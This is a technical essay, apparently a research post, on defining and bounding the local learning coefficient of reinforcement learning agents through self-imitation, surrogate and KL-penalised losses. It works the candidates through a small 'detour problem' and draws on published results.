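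This loss is standard in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that fitting a policy to an expert's recorded actions with the logarithmic loss amounts to maximum likelihood estimation of the expert's distribution over rollouts. Here the expert is the trained policy itself. There is no reason to train on this loss, because the policy already minimizes it, but we can still measure the shape of the loss around that minimum.

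### The case for freezing

The self-imitation loss has a minimum at w* because K(w*) = 0 and K is never negative. This holds for any policy, including a partly trained one. A regret coefficient, by contrast, requires w* to be a local minimum of the regret, which is hard to check in a large network.

Standard singular learning theory also applies. The rollouts are independent samples from one distribution, q_w*, and the model reproduces that distribution exactly at w*. Watanabe's variance condition therefore holds, and only his usual technical requirements remain.

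The formula doesn't include reward, so the arbitrary unit of reward cannot affect the result. The loss is also unbounded in general, so it shows more clearly than the bounded regret when a sampler has drifted far from w*.

The resulting coefficient is low when the parameters can move in many directions without changing how the agent behaves in the situations it normally encounters. Estimating it takes little compute, because the sampler can draw its batches from the recorded rollouts without running the environment.

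The loss averaged over all possible rollouts has its minimum at w*, but the loss on a finite sample of actions has its minimum slightly elsewhere. Suppose the policy at w* takes the detour a third of the time, and 110 of 300 recorded rollouts include it. The likelihood is then highest for a policy that takes the detour 36.7% of the time, so a sampler could find points with lower loss than w*. To avoid this, the loss can compare the full action probabilities of the candidate policy and the policy at w* at each recorded observation, instead of scoring the sampled actions. This loss has its minimum, exactly zero, at w* for every sample.

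### Precedents

No published paper seems to have proposed this loss for defining the LLC of a reinforcement learning agent. Its closest relative comes from research on the internal workings of neural networks. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) wanted to count the ways a network's parameters can change without changing the function it computes. The training loss is unsuitable for this because networks that compute different functions can have the same average loss, and because the networks people want to study are often not at a minimum of it.

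Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define a behavioral loss, the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's on the training data. They add that the KL divergence may suit language models better. The behavioral loss becomes the self-imitation loss when it uses the KL divergence and the data are the observations from frozen rollouts.

Measuring the LLC on a chosen data distribution also has a precedent. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimated separate coefficients for the attention heads of small language models, the components that move information between positions in a text. Two heads had nearly identical coefficients on the general training text but clearly different ones on computer code. The paper also used a smaller, one-layer model as the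 source of the data. Wang and colleagues note that their estimator assumes the network is at a local minimum, which it is unlikely to have reached midway through training. Taking both the data and the target from the network under study avoids this problem.

### Stable and optimal are different things

*Performative Prediction* explains more generally what happens when someone freezes data that respond to a model. It calls a model w performatively optimal if w minimises L(w, w), the loss on the data that the model itself brings about. It calls a model w* performatively stable if w* minimises L(w, w*) over w, so that no other model has a lower loss on the data that w* brings about.

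Their example is a coin whose bias depends on a feature X, equal to 1 or −1, and on the predictor's parameter θ. The probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, and the model predicts 1/2 + θX. Under squared error, the stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, these are 0.25 and about 0.33. On data frozen at θ = 0.25, the loss is minimized at 0.25. The loss that accounts for the coin's response to θ is still falling there as θ increases, so it has no local minimum at 0.25 and therefore no LLC there.

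The same authors point out that reinforcement learning fits this framework. Training also often stops at stable points. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of online learning algorithms converges to stability, no matter how the data depend on the model. This supports freezing, because a frozen loss can have a minimum where training stops even if the full loss has no minimum there.

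But stability is a weak property. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a setting in which the environment's rewards and transitions also respond to the deployed policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a result that a stable policy in this setting can be suboptimal, although it is optimal for the fixed environment it induces. Under the self-imitation loss, every policy is stable, even one that fails in every episode, because the target also comes from the policy. The coefficient therefore describes a policy's behaviour without implying that the behaviour is good.

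### What freezing loses

In the detour problem, let the trained policy take the detour with probability p* and then err with probability q*. Write D(a ‖ b) for the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities a and b. The self-imitation loss is

K(x, y) = D(p* ‖ x²) + p* · D(q* ‖ y²).

The factor p* in the second term is how often the trained policy reaches the second choice. When the trained policy is at the origin, p* = 0, so K = −log(1 − x²), which is about x² for small x. K does not depend on y, and the local learning coefficient is λ = 1/2, with multiplicity m = 1.

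Every policy with x = 0 has this same self-imitation loss, however often it would make the wrong second choice. The regret distinguishes the origin from the other policies with x = 0, because it has m = 2 there. In a square of side 0.2 around the origin, the area with regret below 10⁻⁸ is about 56 times the area with self-imitation loss below 10⁻⁸. Most of the extra area comes from policies that take the detour more often and then choose correctly. They lose almost no reward, but they behave differently from the trained policy.

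A softmax policy would reach the second choice occasionally, so y would have some effect. If p* is one in a million, the exact coefficient is 1, because both parameters matter. However, y can contribute at most about 1.7 millionths at q* = 0, so it is effectively free at any larger tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues propose handling such cases by reading the volume exponent at a chosen tolerance instead of taking the limit ε → 0. They regard the choice of tolerance as an open problem. In this example, the exponent would be about 1/2 at a tolerance of one in a thousand and 1 at one in a billion.

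Another way to bring back the missing states is to compare the two policies on a fixed set of observations that includes both choices, however often the trained policy reaches them. The trained point remains a minimum. But in the detour problem, both parameters then matter at every policy, so λ is 1 everywhere and the coefficient no longer distinguishes the policies.

Importance weights cannot recover the regret from frozen rollouts if an exactly optimal policy generated them and no rollout can beat the optimum. Every recorded rollout has regret 0, so the estimated regret is zero for every candidate, which makes the estimated coefficient zero too. Elliott and colleagues exclude this case in their proofs by requiring the behaviour policies to lie outside the set of optimal parameters. The self-imitation loss on the same rollouts still gives a coefficient of 1/2 at the origin, because the recorded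 actions carry information about the policy.

### The self-imitation coefficient bounds the regret coefficient

The two coefficients are related at an optimal policy. The derivation below is not from a published source, though parts of it resemble known bounds.

Suppose that w* is optimal and that every rollout the agent could produce has a regret g(τ) between 0 and M, so no rollout beats the optimum. The average of g over rollouts from w* is G(w*) = 0. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so every rollout that w* can produce has regret 0. Call the set of these rollouts A, and let u(w) be the probability that a candidate w produces a rollout outside A. Only rollouts outside A can add to the candidate's regret, and each adds at most M, so

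G(w) ≤ M · u(w).

The self-imitation loss is the average of −log[q_w(τ)/q_w*(τ)] over rollouts from w*. By Jensen's inequality, the average of −log z is at least −log of the average of z. The average of the ratio q_w(τ)/q_w*(τ) is the total probability that w gives to the set A, which is 1 − u(w). Therefore

K(w) ≥ −log(1 − u(w)) ≥ u(w).

Combining the two results gives G(w) ≤ M · K(w).

Any parameter with K below ε therefore has G below Mε, so the region where K < ε lies inside the region where G < Mε and has at most the same volume. A constant factor in ε does not change the exponent, so the regret's λ is at most the self-imitation loss's λ. If the two λ's are equal, the regret's multiplicity is at least as large.

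The bound holds even though K does not depend on what the agent would do in states that w* never visits. A candidate can reach such a state only by leaving the set A, which already raises K, and the bound allows for the worst possible result afterwards.

In the detour problem, M = 1. Consider the optimal policy with p = 1/3 and q = 0, which has x ≈ 0.577 and y = 0. Near this point the regret is about y²/3, and x can vary freely, so λ = 1/2. If s is the change in x, the self-imitation loss is about 3s² + y²/3, so λ = 1. The two values differ because taking the detour more or less often changes the agent's behaviour but not its reward. In a square of side 0.2 around this point, the regret is below 0.0001 on an area of about 0.007, and the self-imitation loss is below 0.0001 on an area of about 0.0003.

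| Policy (x, y) | Regret: λ, m | Self-imitation: λ, m |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1/2, 2 | 1/2, 1 |
| (0.577, 0) | 1/2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5), not optimal | not a minimum | 1, 1 |

The self-imitation coefficient is higher for the optimal policy that takes the detour than for optimal policies that never take it, because its rollouts contain two choices instead of one. Comparing agents by this coefficient therefore mixes the complexity of their behaviour with the variety of situations they encounter. The same problem arises within a single training run, because each checkpoint has its own data and its own loss.

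Choices that make no difference to the reward can also add to the coefficient. In the gridworld that Elliott and colleagues studied, the agent walks to a goal on an 11 by 11 grid. In 12,100 of the 14,520 possible configurations, the goal is in a different row and column from the agent, so two moves are equally good. How often an optimal agent chooses each move affects the self-imitation loss but not the regret.

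### How far the inequality extends

Foster and colleagues prove a bound closely related to G ≤ M · K. If a deterministic expert earns a total reward between 0 and R, an imitator's shortfall is at most 4R times the squared Hellinger distance between their rollout distributions, a measure of difference that never exceeds the KL divergence. The expert need not be optimal, and the environment may be random. The bound has no factor for episode length, unlike an earlier analysis of imitation, which included one because a single mistake can take the imitator into unfamiliar states where it makes more mistakes.

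For an expert that acts randomly, the bound of Foster and colleagues has an extra term proportional to the Hellinger distance. This term depends on how much the expert's random choices affect its return, and they prove that this dependence is unavoidable in general. When the agent observes the full state, an exactly optimal policy can randomize only among equally good actions, so the extra term is zero.

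If the best policy in the model still makes mistakes, the inequality can reverse. Suppose an exploration rule forces an agent to err at least 10% of the time, and its error probability is 0.1 + u² for a single weight u. The best policy the rule allows is u = 0, and the regret relative to that policy is u², which gives λ = 1/2. With rollouts frozen at u = 0, the self-imitation loss is about 5.6u⁴ for small u, which gives λ = 1/4. Because the frozen rollouts already contain mistakes, a slight increase in the error rate is hard to detect, although it reduces reward proportionally.

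This also limits the claim by Bushnaq and colleagues that the LLC of the behavioral loss is always at least as high as that of the training loss. They argue that zero behavioral loss is a stricter requirement than equal training loss. That argument compares the sets of parameters that minimize each loss, but the LLC also depends on how fast the loss rises nearby. For example, suppose a model always outputs u² when the correct answer is −1. Near u = 0, the training loss (u² + 1)² exceeds its minimum by about 2u², so λ = 1/2, but the behavioral loss is u⁴, so λ = 1/4.

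Softmax policies are an intermediate case, since they are never exactly optimal when mistakes are possible. Let δ be the probability that the trained policy produces a rollout with positive regret. By the same kind of argument, a candidate that does so with probability 10δ has a self-imitation loss K of at least 6.7δ. Its regret is at most 10δM, which is at most about 1.5 · M · K. The inequality therefore holds approximately for candidates that produce such rollouts much more often than the trained policy, but it can be false for candidates that produce them about as often.

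## Using the surrogate loss that the optimiser sees

A reinforcement learning program computes a loss at every update so that automatic differentiation has a function to differentiate. Researchers call this loss a surrogate because it stands in for the regret. It is the easiest loss to use in an LLC estimator because the training code already contains it.

The surrogate loss is worth trying because gradient descent follows it, so its geometry might seem to be what shapes the network. Unlike the regret, it needs only one batch of recorded rollouts, and unlike the self-imitation loss, it includes the reward. It also stays fixed during an update, so an algorithm that takes many gradient steps on one batch is doing ordinary minimisation for those steps. The surrogate is meant to be accurate near the current policy, which seems to suit the LLC, a local quantity.

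No published work appears to define an agent's LLC this way or argue for doing so. The main problem is that the surrogate matches only the value and slope of the regret at the current parameters, while the LLC depends on the shape of the loss beyond its slope.

### What each surrogate holds fixed

Let w′ be the parameters that collected the batch and w the parameters that the optimiser is changing. The simplest surrogate is the REINFORCE pseudo-loss,

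−(average over recorded steps) Â(s, a) · log π_w(a | s).

The weight Â(s, a) is an estimate of the advantage, which is how much more return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s than π_w′ earns on average from s. Basic REINFORCE uses the return as the weight. The states, actions and weights stay fixed, and only the log-probabilities depend on w. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) says that taking several steps on this loss with the same rollouts is "not well-justified" and often leads to destructively large updates.

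Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002, replaces the log-probability with the ratio π_w(a | s) / π_w′(a | s). This ratio is an importance weight for a single action, so the loss accounts for how often the candidate would choose each action, but the distribution of states and the advantages still come from w′. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) optimises the same surrogate while limiting the average KL divergence between the old and new policies.

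Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) drops the limit and clips the ratio instead. With a clip range of 0.2, which is adjustable, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage stops improving the loss once the ratio passes 1.2. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops helping once the ratio falls below 0.8. The clipped loss holds fixed everything that the unclipped surrogate does. The full PPO loss can also include an error term for a network that predicts returns and a bonus for random behaviour. If the policy and the predictor share parameters, the coefficient of the full loss would partly measure the complexity of predicting returns.

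GRPO, an algorithm for training language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer a weight. The weight is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards plus a small constant. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The answers, the mean and the standard deviation all stay fixed during the update.

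### Correct to first order

The performance difference lemma, also from Kakade and Langford, shows how close the surrogate is to the regret. Let V′(s) be the expected return of π_w′ from state s. The advantage A′(s, a) is the expected reward of the step, plus V′ at the next state, minus V′(s). If we add up the advantages along a rollout of another policy π_w, the intermediate values of V′ cancel. What remains is the return of that rollout minus V′ at the start. Averaging over rollouts gives

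G(w) = G(w′) − Σ_s d_w(s) Σ_a π_w(a | s) A′(s, a),

where d_w(s) is the expected number of visits to s under π_w, with later visits discounted if rewards are.

This formula is exact, but d_w is hard to work with because it depends on everything the candidate does. TRPO's surrogate replaces d_w with d_w′, which the recorded rollouts can estimate. Call the resulting loss S(w). The difference is

G(w) − S(w) = −Σ_s [d_w(s) − d_w′(s)] · [Σ_a π_w(a | s) A′(s, a)].

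Both brackets are zero at w = w′, the second because a policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero. Their product therefore has zero value and zero gradient there. So the surrogate and the regret have the same value and gradient at w′, but their second derivatives generally differ.

The surrogate is accurate enough for an optimiser. Schulman and colleagues prove in the TRPO paper that the true return falls short of the surrogate's prediction by at most a constant times the square of the largest change in the policy at any state. Away from a minimum, the improvement from a small step is proportional to the step's size, so it outweighs this quadratic error. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the error can be as large as the rise in loss that the LLC measures.

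Larger steps cause problems even for optimisation. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the PPO loss on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that the random initial policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped loss averaged 0.82. The loss with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39, mainly because it did very badly on one task.

*Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (2020) treats the TRPO surrogate as the first term of a series for the return, and adds higher-order terms. In *DiCE*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) approach the same problem through automatic differentiation. They show that a surrogate loss gives wrong higher-order derivatives because it treats sampled costs as constants. In their example, the surrogate gives a second derivative of −2 instead of the correct −4.

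The remedy multiplies each cost by exp(log-probability − the same log-probability treated as a constant). This factor equals 1 at the current parameters and gives correct derivatives of every order. If we hold the constant part at w′ while w varies, the factor becomes the importance weight. Correcting the surrogate's derivatives at every order therefore gives the importance-weighted regret again.

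Elliott and colleagues avoid the problem by taking each gradient at the parameters that just produced the rollouts and averaging the regret itself.

### The detour problem under the surrogate

In the detour problem, with rollouts from (x′, y′), the TRPO surrogate works out to

S(x, y) = y′²x² + x′²y² − x′²y′².

The regret is x²y². It differs from the surrogate loss by (x² − x′²)(y² − y′²), which is the change in the probability of taking the detour times the change in the probability of a mistake.

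At the origin, x′ = y′ = 0 and the surrogate is zero for every candidate. The low-loss volume therefore does not shrink, so λ = 0, whereas the regret has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The surrogate has no slope in x because the trained policy would choose correctly after a detour, and no slope in y because that policy never reaches the second choice. Regret is nonzero only when both x and y are nonzero, and the surrogate omits this joint effect.

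At (0, y′) with y′ ≠ 0, the surrogate is y′²x², and both losses give λ = 1/2 and m = 1. At (0.5, 0.5), the surrogate is 0.25x² + 0.25y² − 0.0625. It falls towards the origin, so it has no minimum, and therefore no LLC, at the trained point.

The agreement at (0, y′) requires a sum over all actions, including ones the policy never takes. A PPO batch from (0, 0.8) contains only the action "direct", whose advantage is zero, so the loss is constant. The TRPO paper describes sampling several actions from each visited state, which would show how much reward the detour loses but requires resetting the environment to those states.

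The pseudo-loss has a further problem, because its shape depends on a choice that leaves the expected gradient at w′ unchanged. Take rollouts from (0.5, 0.5), where the detour and the mistake each have probability p = q = 1/4. If the weights are returns, the expected pseudo-loss is smallest at p = 0.2 and q = 0. If the weights are advantages, it is

(3/64) · [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(q/(1 − q))],

which falls without limit as p or q approaches zero. Both versions have slope 1/4 in p and 1/4 in q at the trained point, the same as the regret, but neither has a minimum there. An SGLD sampler would move downhill and return a negative estimate.

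At an optimal policy of the detour problem, every rollout has return 1, so the return-weighted pseudo-loss is the negative log-likelihood of the frozen rollouts. The advantage-weighted version is zero for every candidate, because every recorded action has advantage zero.

| Policy (x, y) | Regret | TRPO surrogate | Pseudo-loss, return weights | Pseudo-loss, advantage weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
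| (0, 0.8) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 1/2 (m = 2) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (0.577, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | not a minimum | not a minimum | not a minimum | not a minimum |

GRPO would also give 0 at all three optimal policies, because when every answer in a group is correct, each reward equals the group's mean and every weight is zero.

### The surrogate coefficient is a lower bound at optimal policies

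At an optimal policy, the TRPO surrogate's local learning coefficient is at most that of the regret, provided that there are finitely many states and actions, episodes have bounded length and the agent observes the full state. The argument below does not come from a published source.

Let w′ be optimal. It attains the best possible value at every state it visits, so no action there has a positive advantage, and S is zero at w′ and never negative. Suppose an action at a visited state has advantage −c. A candidate close to w′ behaves almost like w′ after that action, so it loses at least c/2 by taking it. The candidate also reaches each visited state at least half as often as w′ does. Its regret G is at least its loss from any one visited state onward, weighted by how often it reaches that state, because switching to optimal play there could not beat the optimum. So G is at least a quarter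 of any single state's contribution to S. With N visited states (counting a state separately for each time step), S ≤ 4N · G near w′.

Any candidate with regret below ε then has a surrogate loss below 4Nε, so the surrogate's low-loss region is at least as large and its λ is at most the regret's. Where no rollout can beat the optimum, the self-imitation coefficient is at least the regret's, so the regret's coefficient lies between the two. Recorded rollouts are enough to estimate the upper bound, but estimating the lower bound also requires the advantages of actions that the trained policy never takes, which means running new episodes.

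The lower bound can be as weak as 0, as it is at the origin. It also fails to hold at policies that are not optimal. For example, if the reward for "direct" is changed to 1/2, both first actions are worth 1/2 under the policy x = 0, y² = 1/2, which would choose correctly half the time after a detour. The surrogate is therefore constant and λ = 0. But this policy is not a local minimum of the regret, because a candidate that takes the detour slightly more often and errs slightly less often has a higher expected reward.

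### Clipping and analyticity

Watanabe's theory, and its extension by Elliott and colleagues, assumes that the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. An analytic function that is constant on some open region is constant everywhere on a connected domain. PPO's clipped loss is not analytic because it is constant wherever clipping removes the gradient from every sample, but varies elsewhere.

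For the detour problem with rollouts from (0.5, 0.5) and a clip range of 0.2, the clipped loss has slope 1/4 in p while p is above 0.2. Below 0.2, the "detour" term stops changing and the slope falls to 1/16. Below 0.1, the "direct" term also stops changing and the slope is zero. The same thresholds hold for q. An optimiser that repeatedly descends this loss reaches p = q = 0.1 and stops. This policy is a minimum of the clipped loss, with λ = 0 because the loss is constant on the square between it and the origin. Its regret is 0.01, and regret continues to fall towards the origin.

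Clipping does not change the exact coefficient at w′, because all ratios equal 1 there and the clipped and unclipped losses agree in a small enough ball around it. But that ball can be tiny. If w′ gives an action a probability of one in a million, the ratio leaves the clipping range when that probability changes by two in ten million. A sampler that takes steps of practical size will cross such thresholds. The optimiser is also meant to move away from w′. Schulman and colleagues plotted the first update on a simulated hopping robot and found that the clipped objective was highest at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the starting policy.

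### What finite groups of rollouts optimise

The surrogate changes with every batch, but the average update may still follow the gradient of one fixed function. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that this holds for several algorithms that train language models with binary rewards. If P is the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly, these algorithms perform stochastic gradient ascent on h(P) averaged over prompts, where h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. For REINFORCE, h(P) = P. For a method that trains only on the correct answers in each group of sampled answers, h is close to log P. For GRPO, h approaches a multiple of arcsin √P as the groups grow.

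In a group of M answers, the weight on each answer depends only on whether it is correct and how many of the other M − 1 are correct. For a fixed number of correct answers among the others, the expected update from one answer is the gradient of P times the difference between its weight if correct and its weight if wrong. Averaging over that number gives h′(P) times the gradient of P, which is the gradient of h(P).

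Unlike a batch loss, h(1) − h(P) depends on w alone, so it can be used to define an LLC. If some parameter setting answers every prompt correctly and h has a finite, positive slope at P = 1, the loss near that setting lies between two constant multiples of the regret, so both give the same λ. For GRPO with groups of M, Davis and Recht's formula for h′ gives a slope of √(M − 1) at P = 1, ignoring the small constant in the denominator. This is about 2.6 for groups of 8 and 7.9 for groups of 64.

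The arcsine limit behaves differently because its slope at P = 1 is infinite. With failure probability u = 1 − P, the loss 2 arcsin √1 − 2 arcsin √P is about 2√u, which is below ε when u is below ε²/4, so the coefficient doubles. In the detour problem the loss becomes about 2|xy|, which is not analytic and has λ = 1 instead of 1/2. With groups of 64, GRPO's true objective would behave like the arcsine at failure rates well above 1/64 and like ordinary regret well below it, so an estimate could depend on which range the sampler explores.

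*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) constructs a family of objectives whose slope approximates P^(−κ), where κ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning and κ = 1 gives maximum likelihood. The slope at P = 1 is exactly 1 for every κ and every group size, so when the model can solve every prompt, all the objectives have the same local learning coefficient as the regret.

Zheng also gives two estimators with the same expected gradient. When every answer in a group is correct, one weights each answer by 1 and the other by 0. If an LLC estimator used them as batch losses, its estimates would differ in the same way as those for the return-weighted and advantage-weighted pseudo-losses in the table, although both optimise the same objective.

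The choice of h matters more when no setting of the weights solves every prompt. Davis and Recht point out that any increasing h gives the same problem for a single prompt, but that the effects of h are hard to predict when there are several. Suppose one weight c, between 0 and 1, gives success probability c on one prompt and 0.9(1 − c) on another. The average success probability is highest at c = 1, while the average of its logarithm is highest at c = 1/2. The two objectives have different best policies, so a coefficient measured at one policy gives no information about the coefficient at the other.

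## Turning reinforcement learning into fitting a fixed distribution

The regret needs an extended version of singular learning theory, and the surrogate loss changes with every batch. Both difficulties would disappear if reinforcement learning fitted one unchanging distribution over rollouts, as supervised learning fits the distribution that produced its data. The loss would then be a divergence from that distribution, and Watanabe's theory would apply without extension. On this view, an agent's LLC is hard to define because the objective is written as a reward, so the objective should be rewritten before any measurement.

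The idea of rewriting reinforcement learning as fitting a fixed distribution is older than the LLC. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes a framework called control as inference, which adds a yes-or-no variable to every step that is true if the step was "optimal". The probability of "true" is exp(reward), after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. Finding a good policy then means inferring which actions an agent took, given that every step was optimal. This condition multiplies the probability of each rollout by the exponential of its total reward.

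### A KL penalty creates a target

Suppose that training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy:

J(w) = R(w) − T · KL(q_w ‖ q_ref).

Here q_ref is the rollout distribution of the reference policy, and the temperature T sets how much reward one unit of divergence costs. In the fine-tuning of language models, the reference is usually the model as it was before fine-tuning. Now define a target distribution that multiplies the reference probability of each rollout by the exponential of its return:

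ρ(τ) = (1/Z) · q_ref(τ) · exp(r(τ)/T),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Since log ρ(τ) = log q_ref(τ) + r(τ)/T − log Z, the divergence of the policy from the target is

KL(q_w ‖ ρ) = KL(q_w ‖ q_ref) − R(w)/T + log Z.

Multiplying by −T and rearranging gives

J(w) = T log Z − T · KL(q_w ‖ ρ).

Z does not depend on w, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from ρ. This divergence is the reverse KL, which averages over rollouts from the policy being trained. The forward KL, KL(ρ ‖ q_w), averages over rollouts from the target, as supervised learning does. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derive this result for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole trajectories of an agent.

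Korbak and colleagues use the result to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Reward alone favours a model that produces only the highest-scoring texts, whereas the target keeps the variety of the reference. They add that methods that minimise the forward KL, which are not reinforcement learning, give comparable results. From this they infer that penalised training succeeds because of the divergence. Their argument is about what makes a good language model and does not settle which loss best measures a policy's complexity.

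In the detour problem, a reference policy with p = q = 1/2 makes both choices at random. Its rollouts are "direct" half the time, a successful detour a quarter of the time and a failed detour a quarter of the time. At T = 1, the target multiplies the probabilities of the two successful outcomes by e and leaves the probability of failure unchanged. After normalisation, the three probabilities are about 0.594, 0.297 and 0.109, so the target policy has p ≈ 0.406 and q ≈ 0.269.

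The policy family contains this target, at x ≈ 0.637 and y ≈ 0.519. A small change in either parameter changes the rollout distribution, so the divergence is bowl-shaped there and λ = 1. The target policy fails in 11% of episodes, so it is not a minimum of the regret and has no regret coefficient.

As the temperature T approaches zero, the target tends to an optimal policy with p = 1/3 and q = 0, and the loss T · KL(q_w ‖ ρ) tends to the regret. However, the coefficient λ is 1 at every positive temperature but 1/2 for the regret near that limiting policy. At T = 0.001 and y = 0, the loss stays below 0.0005 for every x from −0.9 to 0.9, the range the problem allows (so p is at most 0.81). x would therefore be effectively free for a sampler exploring much larger losses, as it is under the regret.

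### When the direction of the divergence does not matter

Standard singular learning theory concerns the forward KL, while penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL. The two divergences have the same local learning coefficient at a parameter w* if w* reproduces the target ρ exactly and the probability ratios z(τ) = q_w(τ)/ρ(τ) stay between two positive constants for all w near w*.

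To see this, write both divergences as averages over the target:

KL(ρ ‖ q_w) = Σ ρ(τ) · (z − 1 − log z),

KL(q_w ‖ ρ) = Σ ρ(τ) · (z log z − z + 1).

The added terms z − 1 average to zero because both distributions sum to one. Both brackets are zero only at z = 1 and are close to (z − 1)²/2 nearby. If every ratio lies between 1/2 and 2, each term of the reverse KL is between 0.79 and 1.26 times the matching term of the forward KL, so the same bounds hold for the totals. Losses that stay within constant factors of each other have the same volume exponent and multiplicity, so both directions have the same λ and m.

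If a problem has finitely many rollouts, the condition holds whenever the target gives each one positive probability, because the ratios are then close to 1 near w*. For long rollouts, the neighbourhood of w* where the ratios stay close to 1 can be tiny. If the probabilities of 1,000 successive actions each differ by 1% in the same direction, the ratio for the whole rollout is about 21,000.

The condition fails if the target excludes a rollout that nearby policies can produce. For the target p = 1/3, q = 0, the forward KL from the target has λ = 1, but the reverse KL is infinite for every candidate that can take the detour and err. The low-loss region for the reverse KL is therefore a line with no area, so it has no volume exponent.

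If the network reproduces the target, then KL(ρ ‖ q_w) is the self-imitation loss of the trained policy. The fixed-target approach then gives the same coefficient as freezing the trained policy's rollouts, so the coefficient is also sensitive to choices that do not affect reward. Unlike freezing rollouts, the fixed target defines where training should end independently of where the network ended up. A network that stopped halfway to the target is not at a minimum of KL(ρ ‖ q_w), although it is at a minimum of its own self-imitation loss.

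We can also sample an ordinary data set from the fixed target ρ. We draw rollouts from the reference and keep each with probability exp((r(τ) − r_max)/T), where r_max is the highest possible return. The kept rollouts are independent samples from ρ. At T = 1 in the detour problem, this keeps every success and about 37% of the failures. It rejects most rollouts when high returns are rare under the reference and the temperature is low.

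### Weighting a likelihood by reward

Several algorithms turn reinforcement learning into supervised learning without an explicit penalty. In reward-weighted regression, the current policy generates a batch of rollouts, and a new policy maximises the log-likelihood of the actions in the batch, each weighted by the return that followed it. The process then repeats with rollouts from the new policy. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, show that the exact solution of one round is

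new π(a | s) = π(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of Q over the old policy's actions. An action with twice the average return becomes twice as likely.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the special case in which every reward is 0 or 1. The model generates several answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest as if they were human-written examples. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this procedure exactly maximises improvement under a limit on how far the policy may move, measured by a χ² divergence. The data determine this limit, so the policy hardly changes if the choice of action hardly affects success.

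*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes the same procedure as a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between inferring hidden data under the current model and refitting the model to the inferred data. Here the hidden data are the reasoning steps that lead to a correct answer.

Within a round, the batch and its weights stay fixed, so the loss is an ordinary weighted likelihood with an ordinary LLC. In the detour problem with rollouts from p = q = 1/2, the failed rollouts have weight zero and the expected log-likelihood is

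(1/2) log(1 − p) + (1/4) log p + (1/4) log(1 − q).

It is largest at p = 1/3 and q = 0, where λ = 1, compared with 1/2 for the regret.

This policy never fails, so a second round leaves it unchanged. But if we add 1 to every reward, which has no effect on the regret, successes have weight 2 and failures have weight 1. The target then moves in every round:

| Round | p | q | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
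| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.385 | 0.200 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.360 | 0.111 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.334 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

Every round has its own loss and minimum. The exponent happens to be 1 at every minimum, but in a larger network it could differ between rounds, and a change could come from the new target as much as from the network.

The end point also depends on the starting policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy takes with positive probability. After k rounds, an action's probability is its initial probability times the product of its Q values so far, divided by the product of the state values. In the detour problem with the original rewards, starting from p = 0.8 and q = 1/2 leads to p = 2/3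 instead of 1/3, and both policies are optimal.

The convergence proofs by Štrupl et al. and by Brun and Sun treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for every state and action. A neural network shares parameters between states, so it may be unable to match a round's target distribution. The weighted likelihood can then still have a minimum, but the network does not reproduce the target there, and Watanabe's variance condition does not automatically hold.

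### Maximum likelihood for success

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) work with tasks that a model either solves or fails. They maximise the average of log P over prompts instead of the average of P, where P is again the probability of a correct answer. They show that the gradient of log P is the average gradient of log q_w(τ) over successful rollouts only. In practice, the algorithm samples N answers, adds up these gradients for the correct ones, and divides by the number of correct answers instead of by N.

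When none of the N answers is correct, there is nothing to average and the update is zero. This makes the expected update differ from the gradient of log P. It is exactly the gradient of a truncated series,

−[u + u²/2 + … + u^N/N], where u = 1 − P.

With N = 1 this is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, and as N grows it approaches log P. Using more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing the noise.

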